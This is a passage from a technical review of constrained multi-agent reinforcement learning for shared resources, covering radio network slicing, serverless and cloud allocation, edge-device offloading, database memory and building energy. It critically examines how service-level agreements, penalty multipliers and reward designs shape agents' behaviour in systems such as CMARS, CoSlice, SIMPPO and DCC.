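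That is encouraging for voluntary schemes, but the experiment fixed participation at the start, with half of the agents in the federation. Dong and colleagues leave free entry and exit during training to future work, along with a measure of how far others can exploit members. The agents therefore never had to decide, as a selfish tenant would, whether to stay in after seeing what the others do.

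## Radio network slices trained to meet service-level agreements

A mobile operator divides one physical network into several virtual ones, called slices, and signs a service-level agreement for each before any agent starts learning. All the slices share the same masts and spectrum.

Researchers usually work with three types of slice. Broadband slices carry video and downloads and need a high data rate. Low-latency slices carry traffic such as online games and machine control, where packets must arrive quickly and reliably. Machine-type slices connect large numbers of sensors that each send little data. (The technical names are eMBB, URLLC and mMTC.)

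*CoSlice* (Wang, Choi and Chen, 2026) requires its broadband slice to deliver at least 3.5 megabits per second to each active user. Its low-latency slice must keep delay and jitter (the variation in delay) below 5 milliseconds and lose less than 0.5% of packets. Its machine-type slice must deliver at least 90% of events, with a delay below 20 milliseconds and losses below 10%.

A base station divides its spectrum into physical resource blocks, each a narrow band of frequencies for a short time. The learning agents decide how many blocks each slice gets for the next time window. Conventional scheduling software inside each slice then assigns those blocks to individual users, often every millisecond.

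Designs differ in what each agent is responsible for. *Flexible RAN Slicing in Open RAN with Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zangooei, Golkarifard and colleagues, describes CMARS, a 2023 system that assigns one agent to each slice of the radio access network (RAN). *SliceFed*, by Mohammadi, Natanzi and colleagues (2026), places one agent at each base station, which divides the whole band. Like CMARS, CoSlice has one agent per slice, but a language model adjusts the agents' priorities.

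| System | The agent observes | It chooses | Its objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CMARS, Zangooei and colleagues | Its slice's traffic, queues and promised service level, averages for other slices, and the blocks left | How many blocks its slice takes | Make full use of the allocated blocks while limiting violations |
| SliceFed, Mohammadi and colleagues | Channel quality, the queue of each slice, the last division and recent performance | How to divide the band among the slices | High throughput with few service failures and abrupt changes, subject to three constraints |
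| CoSlice, Wang and colleagues | Its slice's traffic and service quality, and its current priority setting | How many blocks to request | Few violations and a small request, weighted by the priority setting |

### One level of service under several metrics

An operator has to reduce thousands of measurements to a few numbers before comparing them with an agreement. It can use an average, which counts every measurement equally, or a tail measure, which describes the worst cases. For example, if the 95th percentile of delay is 12 milliseconds, 95% of packets took 12 milliseconds or less. The operator can compute either measure for each slice separately or for all traffic pooled together.

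Suppose three slices carry equal traffic, and the target is for 95% of packets to arrive on time. Two slices deliver 99% on time and the other delivers 87%. The pooled figure is (99 + 99 + 87)/3 = 95%, so the operator exactly meets a pooled target. But 13% of packets arrive late for the customer on the weakest slice, while a target for that slice alone would allow only 5%.

The pooled figure can hide a worse failure when traffic is unequal. If two slices deliver 99% of their packets on time and the weakest carries only a tenth of all packets, the weakest slice's on-time rate can fall to 59% before the pooled figure drops below 95%. A macro-average, the plain mean of the slices' own figures, ignores traffic volume and would reveal the problem here, at about 86%. But the macro-average of 99%, 99% and 87% is also 95%, so only the per-slice figures show that one customer is getting worse service.

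Even those figures don't show why the slice at 87% failed. Its radio channel may be poor, its agent may have learned badly, or another slice's agent may be taking more resources than the operator intended.

Pooling can also hide problems inside a slice. Zangooei and colleagues criticize earlier systems for putting all tenants that want the same type of service into one slice, where a surge in one tenant's demand degrades the others' service and the operator cannot observe or control tenants individually. CMARS gives each tenant its own slice and agent. But its broadband agreements set limits on the average queue and average data rate per user, so some users may get far less than the average even when the slice complies.

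Wang and colleagues measure a violation as the fraction by which the service misses each target, or zero if it meets the target, and then average over the slice's metrics. A broadband user who gets 2.8 megabits per second instead of 3.5 has a violation of 20%. A low-latency slice with a delay of 6 milliseconds instead of 5 also misses that target by 20%, but if its jitter and packet loss are within their limits, averaging over the three metrics reduces the violation to 6.7%.

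The radio link is only part of a packet's journey, so its share of the delay target matters as well. *Odin* (Cheng, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a slice whose total delay must not exceed 100 milliseconds. One way to divide this limit allows 10 milliseconds for the radio network, 60 for the transport network and 30 for the core network. With the blocks it has, the radio network takes 53 milliseconds, so the total is 143 even though the other two networks meet their targets. Allowing 60, 38 and 2 milliseconds instead gives each network a target it can meet. Under the original division, a radio agent could keep missing its target even while using its blocks as well as possible.

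### Limits on averages and limits on risk

In the delay example from earlier, nine requests take 10 milliseconds and a tenth takes 110, so the service just meets a 20-millisecond limit on the average. Whether training pushes the agents to improve it depends on the cost that the multiplier update uses:

| Cost of each request | Average cost in the example | Effect on the price λ with a budget of zero |
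| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay − 20 | 0 | No change |
| max(0, delay − 20) | 9 | Rises |
| 1 if the delay exceeds 20, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | Rises |

With the plain difference, the nine fast requests cancel out the slow one. Cheng and colleagues use "soft constraint" for a limit that allows this cancelling and "hard constraint" for one that does not.

Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, find that when the multiplier method uses the constraint value itself as the penalty, it limits only the expected discounted cost. It does not bound the probability or severity of a violation. They call this guarantee a weak notion of safety and show that changing the penalty strengthens it.

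A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. To keep the probability that a cost C reaches a threshold δ at or below β, the training program replaces C with

1[C ≥ δ] − β

where 1[C ≥ δ] is 1 if the cost reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The average of these ones and zeros is the probability of a violation. When the multiplier method brings the expected penalty down to zero or less, that probability is therefore at most β. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

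If the operator in the delay example allows 5% of requests to be late, the average penalty is 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the Lagrange multiplier keeps rising. If the operator allows 10%, the service meets the constraint. It would still do so if the slow request took 1,100 milliseconds instead of 110, because a chance constraint limits how often requests are late, not how late they are.

To limit severity, Tabas and colleagues use the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction q of cases, where q is chosen in advance. In the example, it is 110 milliseconds for the slowest tenth of requests. If the average of max(0, C − α) is at most η, the conditional value at risk is at most α + η/q. With α = 20 milliseconds and η = 1 millisecond, the slowest tenth can average at most 20 + 1/0.1 = 30 milliseconds.

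They tested both penalties on two simulated agents, each moving towards its own target under a limit on their combined position. The targets lay outside the safe region, so the agents could not reach them without breaking the limit. The chance penalty enforced a 10% limit on violations more effectively than the ordinary cost did. In the severity experiment, by contrast, the ordinary cost made the agents too cautious. Their risk was low, but they gave up reward they could have kept under a direct limit on risk.

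Tabas and colleagues also changed the critic. A critic that estimates the penalized return becomes inaccurate whenever the price changes, so they train separate estimates for reward and cost and combine them using the current price. This sped up training in their experiments.

These guarantees mainly cover the near future, because the cost is discounted. For a discount factor γ, a common measure of the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten steps when γ is 0.9. CMARS sets γ to 0.4 and makes a decision every 50 milliseconds, so its effective horizon is less than a tenth of a second.

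Truncating the cost at zero, as in the middle row of the table, is a simpler way to prevent cancelling. Le, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained MARL for Coexisting TN-NTN Resource Allocation*, do this for agents that assign spectrum at two ground stations and a drone, where every user is promised at least 2 megabits per second. A cost that is never negative can average zero only if there are no violations, so a zero limit on the average requires the agents to meet the constraint at every step. With that limit, the multiplier can rise but never fall. In simulation, their agents achieved the highest throughput of the methods compared and kept violations low, but did not eliminate them as the constraint requires.

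### Constrained training and CMARS

Even with a suitable cost, agents can break a shared limit by changing their policies at the same time. Suppose two agents see the same ten unused blocks. Either could safely take all ten if the other's policy stayed the same, but if both take them, the band is ten blocks short.

MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation), which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, updates the agents in sequence. Zangooei and colleagues explain that this works because the team's advantage (how much better a joint action is than the team's usual behaviour) can be written as a sum with one term per agent, where each term depends on the actions of the agents earlier in the sequence. Each agent improves its own term given the new policies of those earlier agents, while keeping its estimated cost within its budget and its new policy close to its old one.

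Lagrangian multi-agent PPO, from the same 2021 work, replaces these limits with simpler methods. It uses a multiplier for the cost limit and clipping to keep the new policy close to the old one. Clipping removes the gain from moving an action's probability too far in a single update. Zangooei and colleagues chose this algorithm for CMARS because it was the only cooperative, constrained multi-agent method they knew of.

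In each window, the CMARS agents take their blocks one after another. Each agent sees how many blocks remain and summary statistics on the slices whose agents have yet to choose. The program shuffles the order every time so that no slice is always last. All the agents run in one controller, which avoids conflicts between controllers from different makers.

Slices of the same type share a policy that takes the promised service level as an input, so the operator can add another slice of that type without training a new agent. For example, a policy trained to serve two broadband tenants can serve a third as soon as it joins.

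Each agent's reward is 0.8 times its own slice's utilization (the fraction of allocated blocks that the slice uses) plus 1.2 times the average utilization of the other slices, minus 1. Its cost is 0.4 if its own slice violates its agreement, plus 0.6 for every other slice that does. Zangooei and colleagues say they give more weight to the agent's own slice, but the printed cost formula gives more weight to a violation by another slice.

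Without the penalty for violating the agreement, this reward would favour giving slices fewer blocks than they need. A slice that needs 20 blocks but gets only five will use all five, so its utilization is 100%. The penalty keeps an agent from doing this, but it covers only the measurements in the agreement. If the agreement leaves out something that customers care about, the reward gives the agent no reason to provide it.

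In simulation, Zangooei and colleagues compared their system, CMARS, with single-agent methods, an earlier model-based method and MARS, a version of CMARS without the constrained training. They ran each experiment four times.

| Test | Change in violations | Change in resource use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broadband and machine-type slices | −41% | +6% |
| Low-latency slices added | −80% | +20% |
| 12 or 18 slices at once | −50% | +9% |
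| Slices joining and leaving | −8% | −19% |

With a fixed set of slices, CMARS reduced violations partly by using more spectrum. The comparison with MARS is better evidence of the constraint's effect. When low-latency slices were added, MARS used 16.7% less spectrum than CMARS but had 43% more violations. But the two systems also had different reward functions, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference. These totals do not show whether a single tenant had most of the remaining violations.

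It is also unclear how much adjusting the Lagrange multiplier mattered. The settings list a Lagrangian coefficient of 10 and a learning rate for the multiplier of one ten-millionth. If 10 is the multiplier's starting value, it would barely have changed during training, and CMARS would have behaved much like a system with a fixed penalty.

### When no price gives the best policy

The multiplier method assumes that, for some value of the multiplier, the best policy that meets the constraints also has the highest reward after penalties. When several agents act separately, there may be no such value.

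The fast setting of the network link described earlier carried 10 units at a delay cost of 30, and the slow setting carried 4 units at a delay cost of 10. With the average delay cost limited to 20, a single agent could carry an average of 7 units by tossing a coin to choose the setting. Suppose instead that two agents each control half of the link and choose without seeing each other's choice. If they choose different settings, the link carries 5 units at a delay cost of 20.

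Let p and q be the probabilities that the two agents choose fast. The average cost is 10 + 10(p + q), so the limit of 20 requires p + q ≤ 1. The average throughput is 4 + p + q + 4pq. Within the cost limit, it is highest when p and q are both one half, which gives an average throughput of 6 units at an average cost of 20.

With a weight λ on delay cost, the best permitted policy is worth 6 − 20λ. Both agents choosing fast is worth 10 − 30λ, which is higher when λ is below 0.4. Both choosing slow is worth 4 − 10λ, which is higher when λ is above 0.2. So for every λ, at least one of these two policies beats the best permitted one. The two agents switch together from fast to slow at λ = 0.3, as the single agent did.

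When λ is chosen to minimize the maximum penalized return plus λ times the budget, that sum is 7 units. The agents can achieve a return of only 6 within the limit, and the difference of 1 is called a duality gap. They could reach 7 by using a shared coin flip to choose fast or slow together, but with separate flips they choose differently half the time. Tabas and colleagues cite a 2019 result that constrained reinforcement learning with a single agent has no duality gap.

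None of these slicing experiments measures the gap for trained agents, so its practical importance for radio networks is unknown. If the gap is large, tuning the multiplier more carefully will not find the best permitted policy, and the agents would need a different training method or a common signal to coordinate their choices.

### SliceFed and the traffic without a constraint

Mohammadi and colleagues simulated seven neighbouring base stations, each with ten users and 20 megahertz of spectrum. Each base station's agent has three multipliers, which penalize interference with neighbouring cells above a set budget, low-latency packets that take more than 1 millisecond, and spectrum allocations that add up to more than the whole band. Between rounds of local training, a server averages the agents' policy parameters and sends the result back to them. This approach, known as federated learning,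 lets the base stations learn from one another without exchanging their users' data.

Nearly all low-latency packets met the 1-millisecond deadline, even as their rate varied from two to six per millisecond. A rule that divided the band by queue length missed the deadline for about 40% of packets, because it gave a slice more spectrum only after its queue had built up.

Giving each slice a third of the band was also highly reliable, and it earned a higher raw reward than the trained agents. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that an equal split wastes spectrum and ignores interference. But interference in their printed formula depends only on transmit power and channel gains, not on how the band is divided. Under that formula, the agents could not have reduced interference through the choices they controlled. The case for SliceFed over an equal split is therefore weak for this traffic.

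Meanwhile, the broadband queue grew steadily. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to a saturated network and think the agents were right to favour the low-latency and machine-type slices, since broadband traffic tolerates delay. Some queue must grow if demand exceeds capacity. But none of the three constraints limits the broadband queue, so the violation measurements don't show how bad broadband service has become.

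In the experiment, broadband packets arrived at 1.5 per millisecond. If an agent served only 1.4 per millisecond, the queue would grow by 100 packets a second, and after a minute a new packet would wait more than four seconds. The constraints would still hold, even if somebody had trained the agent to neglect broadband users. An operator would notice the delay only by looking at the broadband queue or throughput, and would then have to work out whether the agent or a lack of capacity was causing it.

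### CoSlice and the customers behind the average

CoSlice has no constraint on violations. Each agent instead tries to minimize

z_SLA × violation + z_PRB × (blocks requested / blocks available)

where the two weights z express the slice's current priorities. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a slice with a 20% violation that requests 35% of the blocks incurs a cost of 0.12 + 0.14 = 0.26. The agent can accept more violations to save blocks, and there is no multiplier that keeps rising while the slice falls short of its agreement.

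A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, adjusts the weights instead. It reads a summary of recent traffic and decides for each slice whether to put more weight on meeting the agreement or on saving blocks, or to leave the weights unchanged. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the average violation was 14.8 percentage points for the low-latency slice, 9.2 for broadband and 0.4 for the machine-type slice. The model raised the weight on violations from 0.5 to 0.6 for the low-latency and broadband slices and lowered it to 0.4 for the machine-type slice. The model takes about half a second to make a decision, compared with 6.5 milliseconds for the slice agents, so the agents keep using the old weights until it finishes.

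If the requests exceed the available blocks, the system reduces them all in proportion. In the same example, the average requests added up to about 104% of the band, and each slice received about 7% less than requested.

This rule can reward a slice for requesting more than it needs. Suppose two slices each need 60 of 100 blocks. If both request 60, each gets 50. If one requests 90 and the other still requests 60, the first gets 60 and the second gets 40. The charge for requested blocks discourages this, but an agent that puts too little weight on the charge could take blocks from its neighbours without exceeding the total. Wang and colleagues do not test CoSlice with such an agent.

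Each agent first trains alone under many different weights, and then all the agents train together while sharing the band. Wang and colleagues also prove that an equilibrium exists and that the agents' average regret, roughly how much each could still improve by changing its policy alone, shrinks towards zero as training continues. The regret result assumes that each agent's training objective is convex, so learning cannot get stuck in an inferior local solution. Neural networks like those in CoSlice do not generally satisfy this assumption.

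The evaluation ran actual 5G network software with simulated radio signals. CoSlice had the lowest macro-averaged violations, but the results for individual slices were mixed. The percentages in this table compare CoSlice with the best of four other methods:

| | Three slices | Six slices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean violation | −19.4% | −37.9% |
| 95th percentile | −30.2% | −37.4% |
| 99th percentile | −0.2% | −12.7% |
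| Slices on which CoSlice led | Broadband | Live streaming, bulk transfer, control loops, machine-type |
| Slices on which it gave up performance | Low-latency (moderately), machine-type (slightly higher tail violations) | Video on demand, gaming |

With three slices, most of the improvement came from the broadband slice, and the 99th percentile hardly changed. The machine-type slice had somewhat worse tail violations than under other methods, although Wang and colleagues describe them as still small.

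Adding the language model to independently trained agents reduced the mean violation by 7.6% with three slices and 1.0% with six. Adding the first training stage reduced it by a further 17.6% with three slices and 47.0% with six. That stage teaches the agents to respond to changing weights, so it probably also makes the language model's adjustments more useful. Wang and colleagues did not report results for the first training stage without the language model, which would have shown how much the model contributes once the agents can respond to it.

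With six slices, CoSlice did worse on video on demand and gaming, which Wang and colleagues present as a trade-off for the best overall average. That may be reasonable for an operator that owns all six services. But a gaming company with its own agreement would care only about the gaming slice, and a 37.9% improvement in the average would not make up for late packets.

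## Independently trained agents on shared cloud and edge servers

CMARS and CoSlice train their slice agents together before deployment. Joint training is harder for a cloud provider because customers add and delete applications at any time. One shortcut is to train one agent per application on an otherwise empty server and then run the trained agents side by side.

In 2022, Qiu, Mao and colleagues tested this shortcut in *Reinforcement Learning for Resource Management in Multi-tenant Serverless Platforms*. On a serverless platform, customers upload small functions, such as one that resizes an image, and the provider decides how much hardware each function gets. Each function had its own agent, which could change the number of containers (isolated packages in which copies of the function run) or their processor share and memory limit. The agent observed the function's latency relative to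 a target, its resource use and any change in the rate of requests.

Qiu and colleagues first trained one agent alone on the platform. Its policy stabilized after about 300 episodes, and it kept the processor about 20% busier than a hand-tuned scaling program did, at similar latency. When they ran five such agents at once, each with its own function, the 99th-percentile latency rose to as much as 4.6 times its level with a single agent.

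### Why good agents fail together

Processor shares on this platform are relative weights. Suppose a function holds 512 of 2,048 shares, or 25% of the processor, and its agent adds 256. If no other agent changes its shares, the function then holds 768 of 2,304, or 33%. If a neighbour's agent adds 512 shares at the same moment, the function gets only 768 of 2,816, or 27%. The agent has learned that adding 256 shares fixes a slow function, but in this second case it barely helps.

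*SIMPPO* (Qiu, Mao and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up with 12 functions, describes a conflict of this kind that made tail latency up to 14 times worse. In another example, an agent adds a 256-megabyte container when its server has only 128 megabytes free, so the platform starts it on a new server, which is slow. The container would have fitted on the original server, because a neighbour was removing a 128-megabyte container at that moment.

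The agents in the five-function test had fixed policies, each learned on a server where only that agent's actions changed its share. Training the agents together removes this mismatch between training and test conditions, but each agent then has to learn while the others' behaviour keeps changing. When Qiu and colleagues trained five agents at once, each unaware of the others, the agent they tracked earned 55.9% less reward per episode than it had alone, and its learning curve never stabilised.

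The SIMPPO experiments gave similar results. Agents trained alone had 2.2 to 4.8 times the tail latency when they ran together, and agents that trained together without information about one another did not converge within the same training budget. The experiments don't show whether they would have converged with more training.

### Summarizing the neighbours

Both studies fix this with two changes to training. Each agent's critic receives a summary of all the other agents: their total processor and memory limits, the total of their latest changes, and their average resource use and success in meeting latency targets. SIMPPO adds standard deviations and calls the combination of the environment and the other agents a "virtual agent". The summary's length does not depend on the number of agents, so the provider does not have to rebuild the neural networks when the number of functions changes.

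The other change is to the reward. Each agent now trains on the average reward of all the agents instead of its own.

With these changes, the agents in the earlier study converged after about 500 episodes. Qiu and colleagues then ran 15 functions together and found tail latencies close to those in isolation. Tail latency rose from 1,190 to 1,212 milliseconds for a text-analysis function and from 178.4 to 198.1 milliseconds for a text converter. The second increase is 11% of the isolated latency, though they report it as 9.9% because they divide by the slower figure. Compared with the unaware agents, tail latency fell by a factor of 2.5 to 4.4. With 27 functions, SIMPPO reduced it by a factor of 2 to 4.5.

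When Qiu and colleagues replaced the few selected quantities in the summary with the average of everything the other agents observed, the remaining slowdown grew by a factor of 2.6 to 9.7. Neither study tests the summary and the shared reward separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The reward is also only loosely tied to the service target. In SIMPPO it is

0.3 × S + 0.35 × (processor utilization + memory utilization)

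minus a penalty for impossible or oscillating actions. S is 1 if the function meets its latency target, and otherwise the target divided by the measured latency. A function that meets its target with both utilizations at 60% earns 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. A function that takes twice as long as promised, with both utilizations at 90%, earns 0.15 + 0.63 = 0.78. The measured latencies show that the trained agents did not generally exploit this, but the reward would not have stopped them. The targets were also the researchers' own (each function's 99th-percentile latency in isolation plus 15%), since no commercial provider promised a latency for serverless functions at the time.

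A shared reward suits a provider that owns every agent, but *A Mean-Field Game Approach to Cloud Resource Management with Function Approximation* (Mao, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) treats the tenants as self-interested. A mean-field game replaces the tenants with an infinite population of identical ones, so no single tenant affects the whole and each responds only to the distribution of the others' states.

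Mao and colleagues prove that their learning method approaches a Nash equilibrium of a version of this game that adds a small bonus for random behaviour. The proof covers policies built from linear functions. The error shrinks roughly with the fifth root of the number of updates, so halving it takes about 32 times as many. Real tenants, however, are finite in number and differ from one another. An equilibrium among selfish tenants can also fall well short of the best total, as it did for the four drivers with the new road.

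### Coordinating through a list of limits

A summary of the neighbours is useful only if it is up to date. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (2025) replaces the summary with a list of limits, one per device, that changes only occasionally. The paper calls this framework DCC, for decentralized coordination via constrained Markov decision processes.

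In its example, battery-powered devices collect data that lose value with age. At each step, a device can wait, use energy to process its data itself, or offload the data to a shared edge server, a computer close to the devices. Offloading uses no battery power, but if n devices offload at once, each faces a delay d(n), which is zero for a single device and rises with n. The paper assumes that offloading is the better choice for a device when no others offload. Selfish learners therefore offload too often, for much the same reason that selfish harvesters pick too many apples.

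Device i's limit, θ_i, is a cap on how often it may offload over the long run. The device does not observe how many others are offloading. It assumes that they all use their limits in full, and whenever it offloads it charges itself

d(1 + the sum of the other devices' limits)

This charge stays fixed as long as the limits do. During that time, nothing the other devices learn can change the problem that device i is solving, so the framework removes the non-stationarity that made the serverless agents fail. The drawback is that the charge is an estimate.

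### One update of the limits

DCC runs three loops at different speeds. The two faster loops are the usual multiplier method. In the fastest, each device learns a policy with a penalty λ_i on offloading, and in the second, it adjusts λ_i to stay within its limit. The slowest loop changes the limits to reduce the total cost to all devices.

Suppose ten devices each have a limit of 0.2, and each additional device that offloads adds one unit of delay. Every device then charges itself 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 per offload. Loosening device 1's limit helps device 1 at a rate of λ_1, since the multiplier measures what a slightly looser limit is worth to it. It also slows the other nine devices, each of which is offloading a fifth of the time, so together they lose at a rate of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. (This leaves out constant scale factors.)

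If λ_1 is 2.5, loosening the limit benefits the group by 2.5 − 1.8 = 0.7, and with a step size of 0.01 the limit rises from 0.2 to 0.207. If device 2 has a multiplier of 1.0, a looser limit would leave the group worse off by 0.8, so its limit falls to 0.192. The limits stop changing once, for every device, either the multiplier equals the delay that its offloading causes the others or the limit has reached the end of its permitted range.

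The main experiments estimate these two effects instead of taking them from the multipliers. Each device solves its problem three times: at the current limits, with its own limit slightly changed, and with the others' total slightly changed. Each update therefore takes three rounds of constrained learning, however many devices there are. The printed pseudocode adds the gradient where the derivation subtracts it. Subtraction is correct because the objective is a cost.

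### What the framework guarantees

If delay increases linearly with the number of devices, the estimated charge is correct on average. If the optimal offloading frequencies are also known, the devices' separate solutions combine into the best joint policy.

With a curved delay function, the penalty a device applies to itself is biased. Suppose d(n) = (n − 1)², and nine other devices each offload independently a fifth of the time. The device's penalty is 1.8² = 3.24, but the true average delay is 4.68, because occasional crowding adds far more delay than quiet periods remove. The paper proves a bound on this error. In this example, the bound is 12.96, nine times the actual error of 1.44.

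The paper proves that the limits converge to a local optimum of the approximate total cost, provided that the step sizes shrink at suitable rates and the random test changes are well behaved. The proof assumes that each device finds its best policy and multiplier before the limits change, and that one device's actions can affect another's delay but not its battery or data. The second assumption is plausible for sensors with their own batteries, but less so for functions on one server, because one function's memory use can determine where the next container starts.

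### Experiments with the edge devices

The experiments simulate small systems with up to 50 devices, and results are averaged over 15 runs. They compare DCC with independent learners and with the centrally trained MAPPO. All the methods had the same number of learning steps. DCC started the limits at zero and updated them five times.

DCC beat the independent learners at every system size. In the larger systems, the independent learners did worse than devices that never offloaded. A common reward alone did little to help them coordinate in this setting, which makes it more likely that the summaries mattered in the serverless studies.

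MAPPO was competitive in small systems but performed worse as the number of devices grew. With ten devices, it nearly caught up when given about six times as much training. A single controller for all the devices did reasonably well with ten, but with 20 its cost was about 15 times that of never offloading.

These results support the claim that DCC learns from less experience. They are weaker evidence about real networks, and the paper describes the experiments as a proof of concept. The devices were also fairly similar, whereas the limits matter most when some devices need the server much more than others.

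### Pricing the agreement itself

The limits in DCC coordinate the devices but don't guarantee them any level of service. A device's objective includes the age of its data, but the operator has not agreed to a maximum age. In *MARL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues build a service-level agreement directly into the reward. Their agents divide a database server's buffer pool, which keeps recently used pages in memory so that the database doesn't have to fetch them from disk. The provider has promised its tenants more memory than it owns, twice as much in the experiments.

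The agreement concerns the hit ratio, the fraction of page requests that the memory can answer. For each tenant, the system continuously calculates the hit ratio that the promised memory would have produced. The tenant's SLA cost is any shortfall from that ratio multiplied by the price the tenant pays for its service. If the tenant is doing better than promised, the cost is zero.

Every few seconds, each tenant's agent chooses Grow or Shrink, and an allocator passes the released memory to the tenants whose agents chose Grow. An agent's reward is the fall in its own tenant's SLA cost plus a share of the fall in the costs of the tenants it traded with. Suppose tenant A pays a price of 1 and gives memory to tenant B, which pays 2. A's shortfall grows by two percentage points, which raises its SLA cost by 0.02, while B's shrinks by three points, which lowers its cost by 0.06. If all of B's new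 memory came from A, A's agent earns 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. If only half came from A, the agent is credited with half of B's reduction and earns 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01.

On a working database, Huang and colleagues cut the average SLA cost by 26.3% compared with a fixed division of resources, 20.1% compared with a single shared pool, and 15.4% compared with an adaptive rule. The gains held as the number of tenants rose from eight to 64, but they had trained the agents on the same eight-tenant workload and made the larger tests by copying it. The objective also allows a tenant whose SLA violations cost little to receive much worse service than promised whenever a tenant with more expensive violations gains enough, and the published averages do not show how often that happened.

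*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shared Policy for Cloud Quota Management Problem* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) trains agents with no service-level term in the reward. A quota is the most computing capacity that a user may deploy. Users rarely need their full quotas at the same time, so the total of the quotas can exceed the physical capacity, and one policy decides by how much. Another policy decides what fraction of each user's request to approve.

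The reward combines the fraction of capacity in use with a fairness measure, under which users who deploy more and have a better record of using their quotas should have more of their requests approved. It also penalizes granting more capacity than is available and setting quotas that block a user's demand. The quota penalty is the closest to a service target, but it measures missing capacity rather than how well the user's software runs.

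In simulation, the best version used 84% of capacity. A rule that knew future demand used 87%, and conventional single-agent methods used at most 50%. Results were sensitive to the balance between the two policies' rewards, and one poor setting reduced use to 10%. Cheng and colleagues report that after Microsoft adopted the system internally, the amount of requested quota that teams left unused fell significantly, but they give no figure.

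### Communication, newcomers and agents that ignore the limit

The four designs need very different amounts of communication:

| Design | Service term in the reward | Information exchanged | Frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIMPPO, Qiu and colleagues | Target latency divided by actual latency, at most 1 | Totals and averages over the other functions | Every decision |
| DCC | Age of data and delay, with no promised level | Limits and their estimated effects on cost | After each round of local learning |
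| Buffer pool, Huang and colleagues | Price of the hit-ratio shortfall | Grow or Shrink, plus system averages | Every five seconds |
| Quotas, Cheng and colleagues | None | Each user's requests, usage and record, to a central system | Every round of requests |

SIMPPO requires a coordinator that can inspect every tenant's function, so Qiu and colleagues rule it out for customers who rent whole virtual machines and manage them privately. DCC would suit these customers better because each device has to disclose only a few numbers. The DCC paper suggests exchanging them through broadcasts from the server or agreement among the devices, but does not settle on a method. The next section describes the use of agreement among devices in buildings.

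When five functions joined the original 12 in the SIMPPO experiment, the average reward fell by 16.6% and took about 300 episodes, or 1.2 hours, to recover. New agents started from a model trained on similar functions, which roughly halved the retraining time. Adding ten functions to a group of 20 cut the reward by 42.7%, but adding ten to a group of 110 cut it by only 14.9%, because newcomers change the totals less in a larger group. These averages include the newcomers' poor rewards, so they do not show how much the existing functions lost. Removing five functions also lowered the average, by 11.3%, which suggests that existing functions bear some of the disruption.

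Nobody has tested DCC with a device that joins partway through. In the ten-device example, an eleventh device with a limit of 0.2 would raise every other device's charge from 1.8 to 2.0, so all ten would have to adapt. If the new device started with a limit of zero, the other charges would stay the same, but it could not use the server until the limits changed. The buffer agents and the policy that approves quota requests take inputs of a fixed size, so they would not need new networks when a tenant joins. The policy that sets the total quota observes every user, so its input grows with each arrival. Neither study reports an arrival during operation.

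The consequences of ignoring a limit depend on who enforces it. Quotas are hard caps, so a user cannot deploy more than the system has granted. A buffer agent cannot seize memory either, but it can choose Grow every time. It can gain up to 3% of its proportional share each round, so if the others release enough, it could double its memory in 34 rounds, or less than three minutes. The pool would never exceed its capacity, and the only visible damage would be lower hit ratios for the other tenants.

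In DCC, each device enforces its own limit. Suppose one of the ten devices offloads at every step instead of a fifth of the time. Each of the other nine then faces an average delay of 8 × 0.2 + 1 = 2.6 units per offload, 44% more than the 1.8 it expects. They do not react, because they learn from the declared limits, not the delay they experience. The next update of the limits uses the same estimates, so it does not correct the problem either. The server could detect the excess by counting requests, and could reject those above capacity, but the framework includes neither measure.

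Counting requests would not catch a device that obeys its limit but exaggerates how much it gains from offloading. The next update would loosen that device's limit and tighten the others' as congestion rose. Every device would then stay within its new limit.

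## Buildings that keep a grid limit by postponing demand

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues put one limit on the total electricity that a group of buildings draws from the grid, whereas the edge devices in the previous section each had a separate limit on how often they could use a server. Each building keeps its own copy of the multiplier λ, which penalises grid use, and moves it towards its neighbours' copies, without a central program setting λ.

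Every building has solar panels, a battery and an agent. Each hour, the agent observes the building's demand, the battery's charge and the price of electricity. It then decides how much to draw from the grid and how much from the battery, which the panels charge automatically. If the grid and battery together supply less than the demand, the building postpones the rest. Engineers call this kind of postponement "demand response".

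The agent's reward is the negative of its spending on grid electricity, and it faces two constraints. Under the first, which is shared, the buildings' total grid use must average no more than a cap c, which Amaya-Corredor and colleagues express as a percentage of peak demand. Under the second, each building's unmet demand (demand minus what the grid and battery supply) must average zero over the long run. Without this second constraint, an agent could cut its spending to nothing by never buying electricity.

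The local constraint has its own multiplier, ν. Because this constraint is an equality, ν can be positive or negative, and a negative ν penalizes postponing demand. The two multipliers can therefore have opposing effects, with λ discouraging grid use and ν discouraging the resulting backlog.

The prices, demand and solar output come from CityLearn, an open-source simulator of buildings that manage their energy use. In the version that Vázquez-Canteli, Dey and colleagues (2020) describe in *CityLearn*, a backup controller overrides any action that would leave a building short of heating, cooling or hot water. *MERLIN* (2023), which used the simulator for 17 buildings with batteries and solar panels, likewise notes that it meets all loads whatever the agents do. Agents in that setting could not fail by postponing demand. *CityLearn v2*, by Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues (2024), describes a later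 version that lets agents run heat pumps at partial power but has no model of the grid, so buildings can draw any amount of electricity except during an outage. Both the cap and the option to postpone are therefore additions by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues.

### A policy that takes the price as an input

The network link described earlier switched between its fast and slow settings whenever the price crossed 0.3, and no other fixed price gave the right mixture. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with two constraints. An agent patrols a base and two posts. It must spend at least a third of its time at each post, and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it has to move to a post, and from a post it can stay or return to the base.

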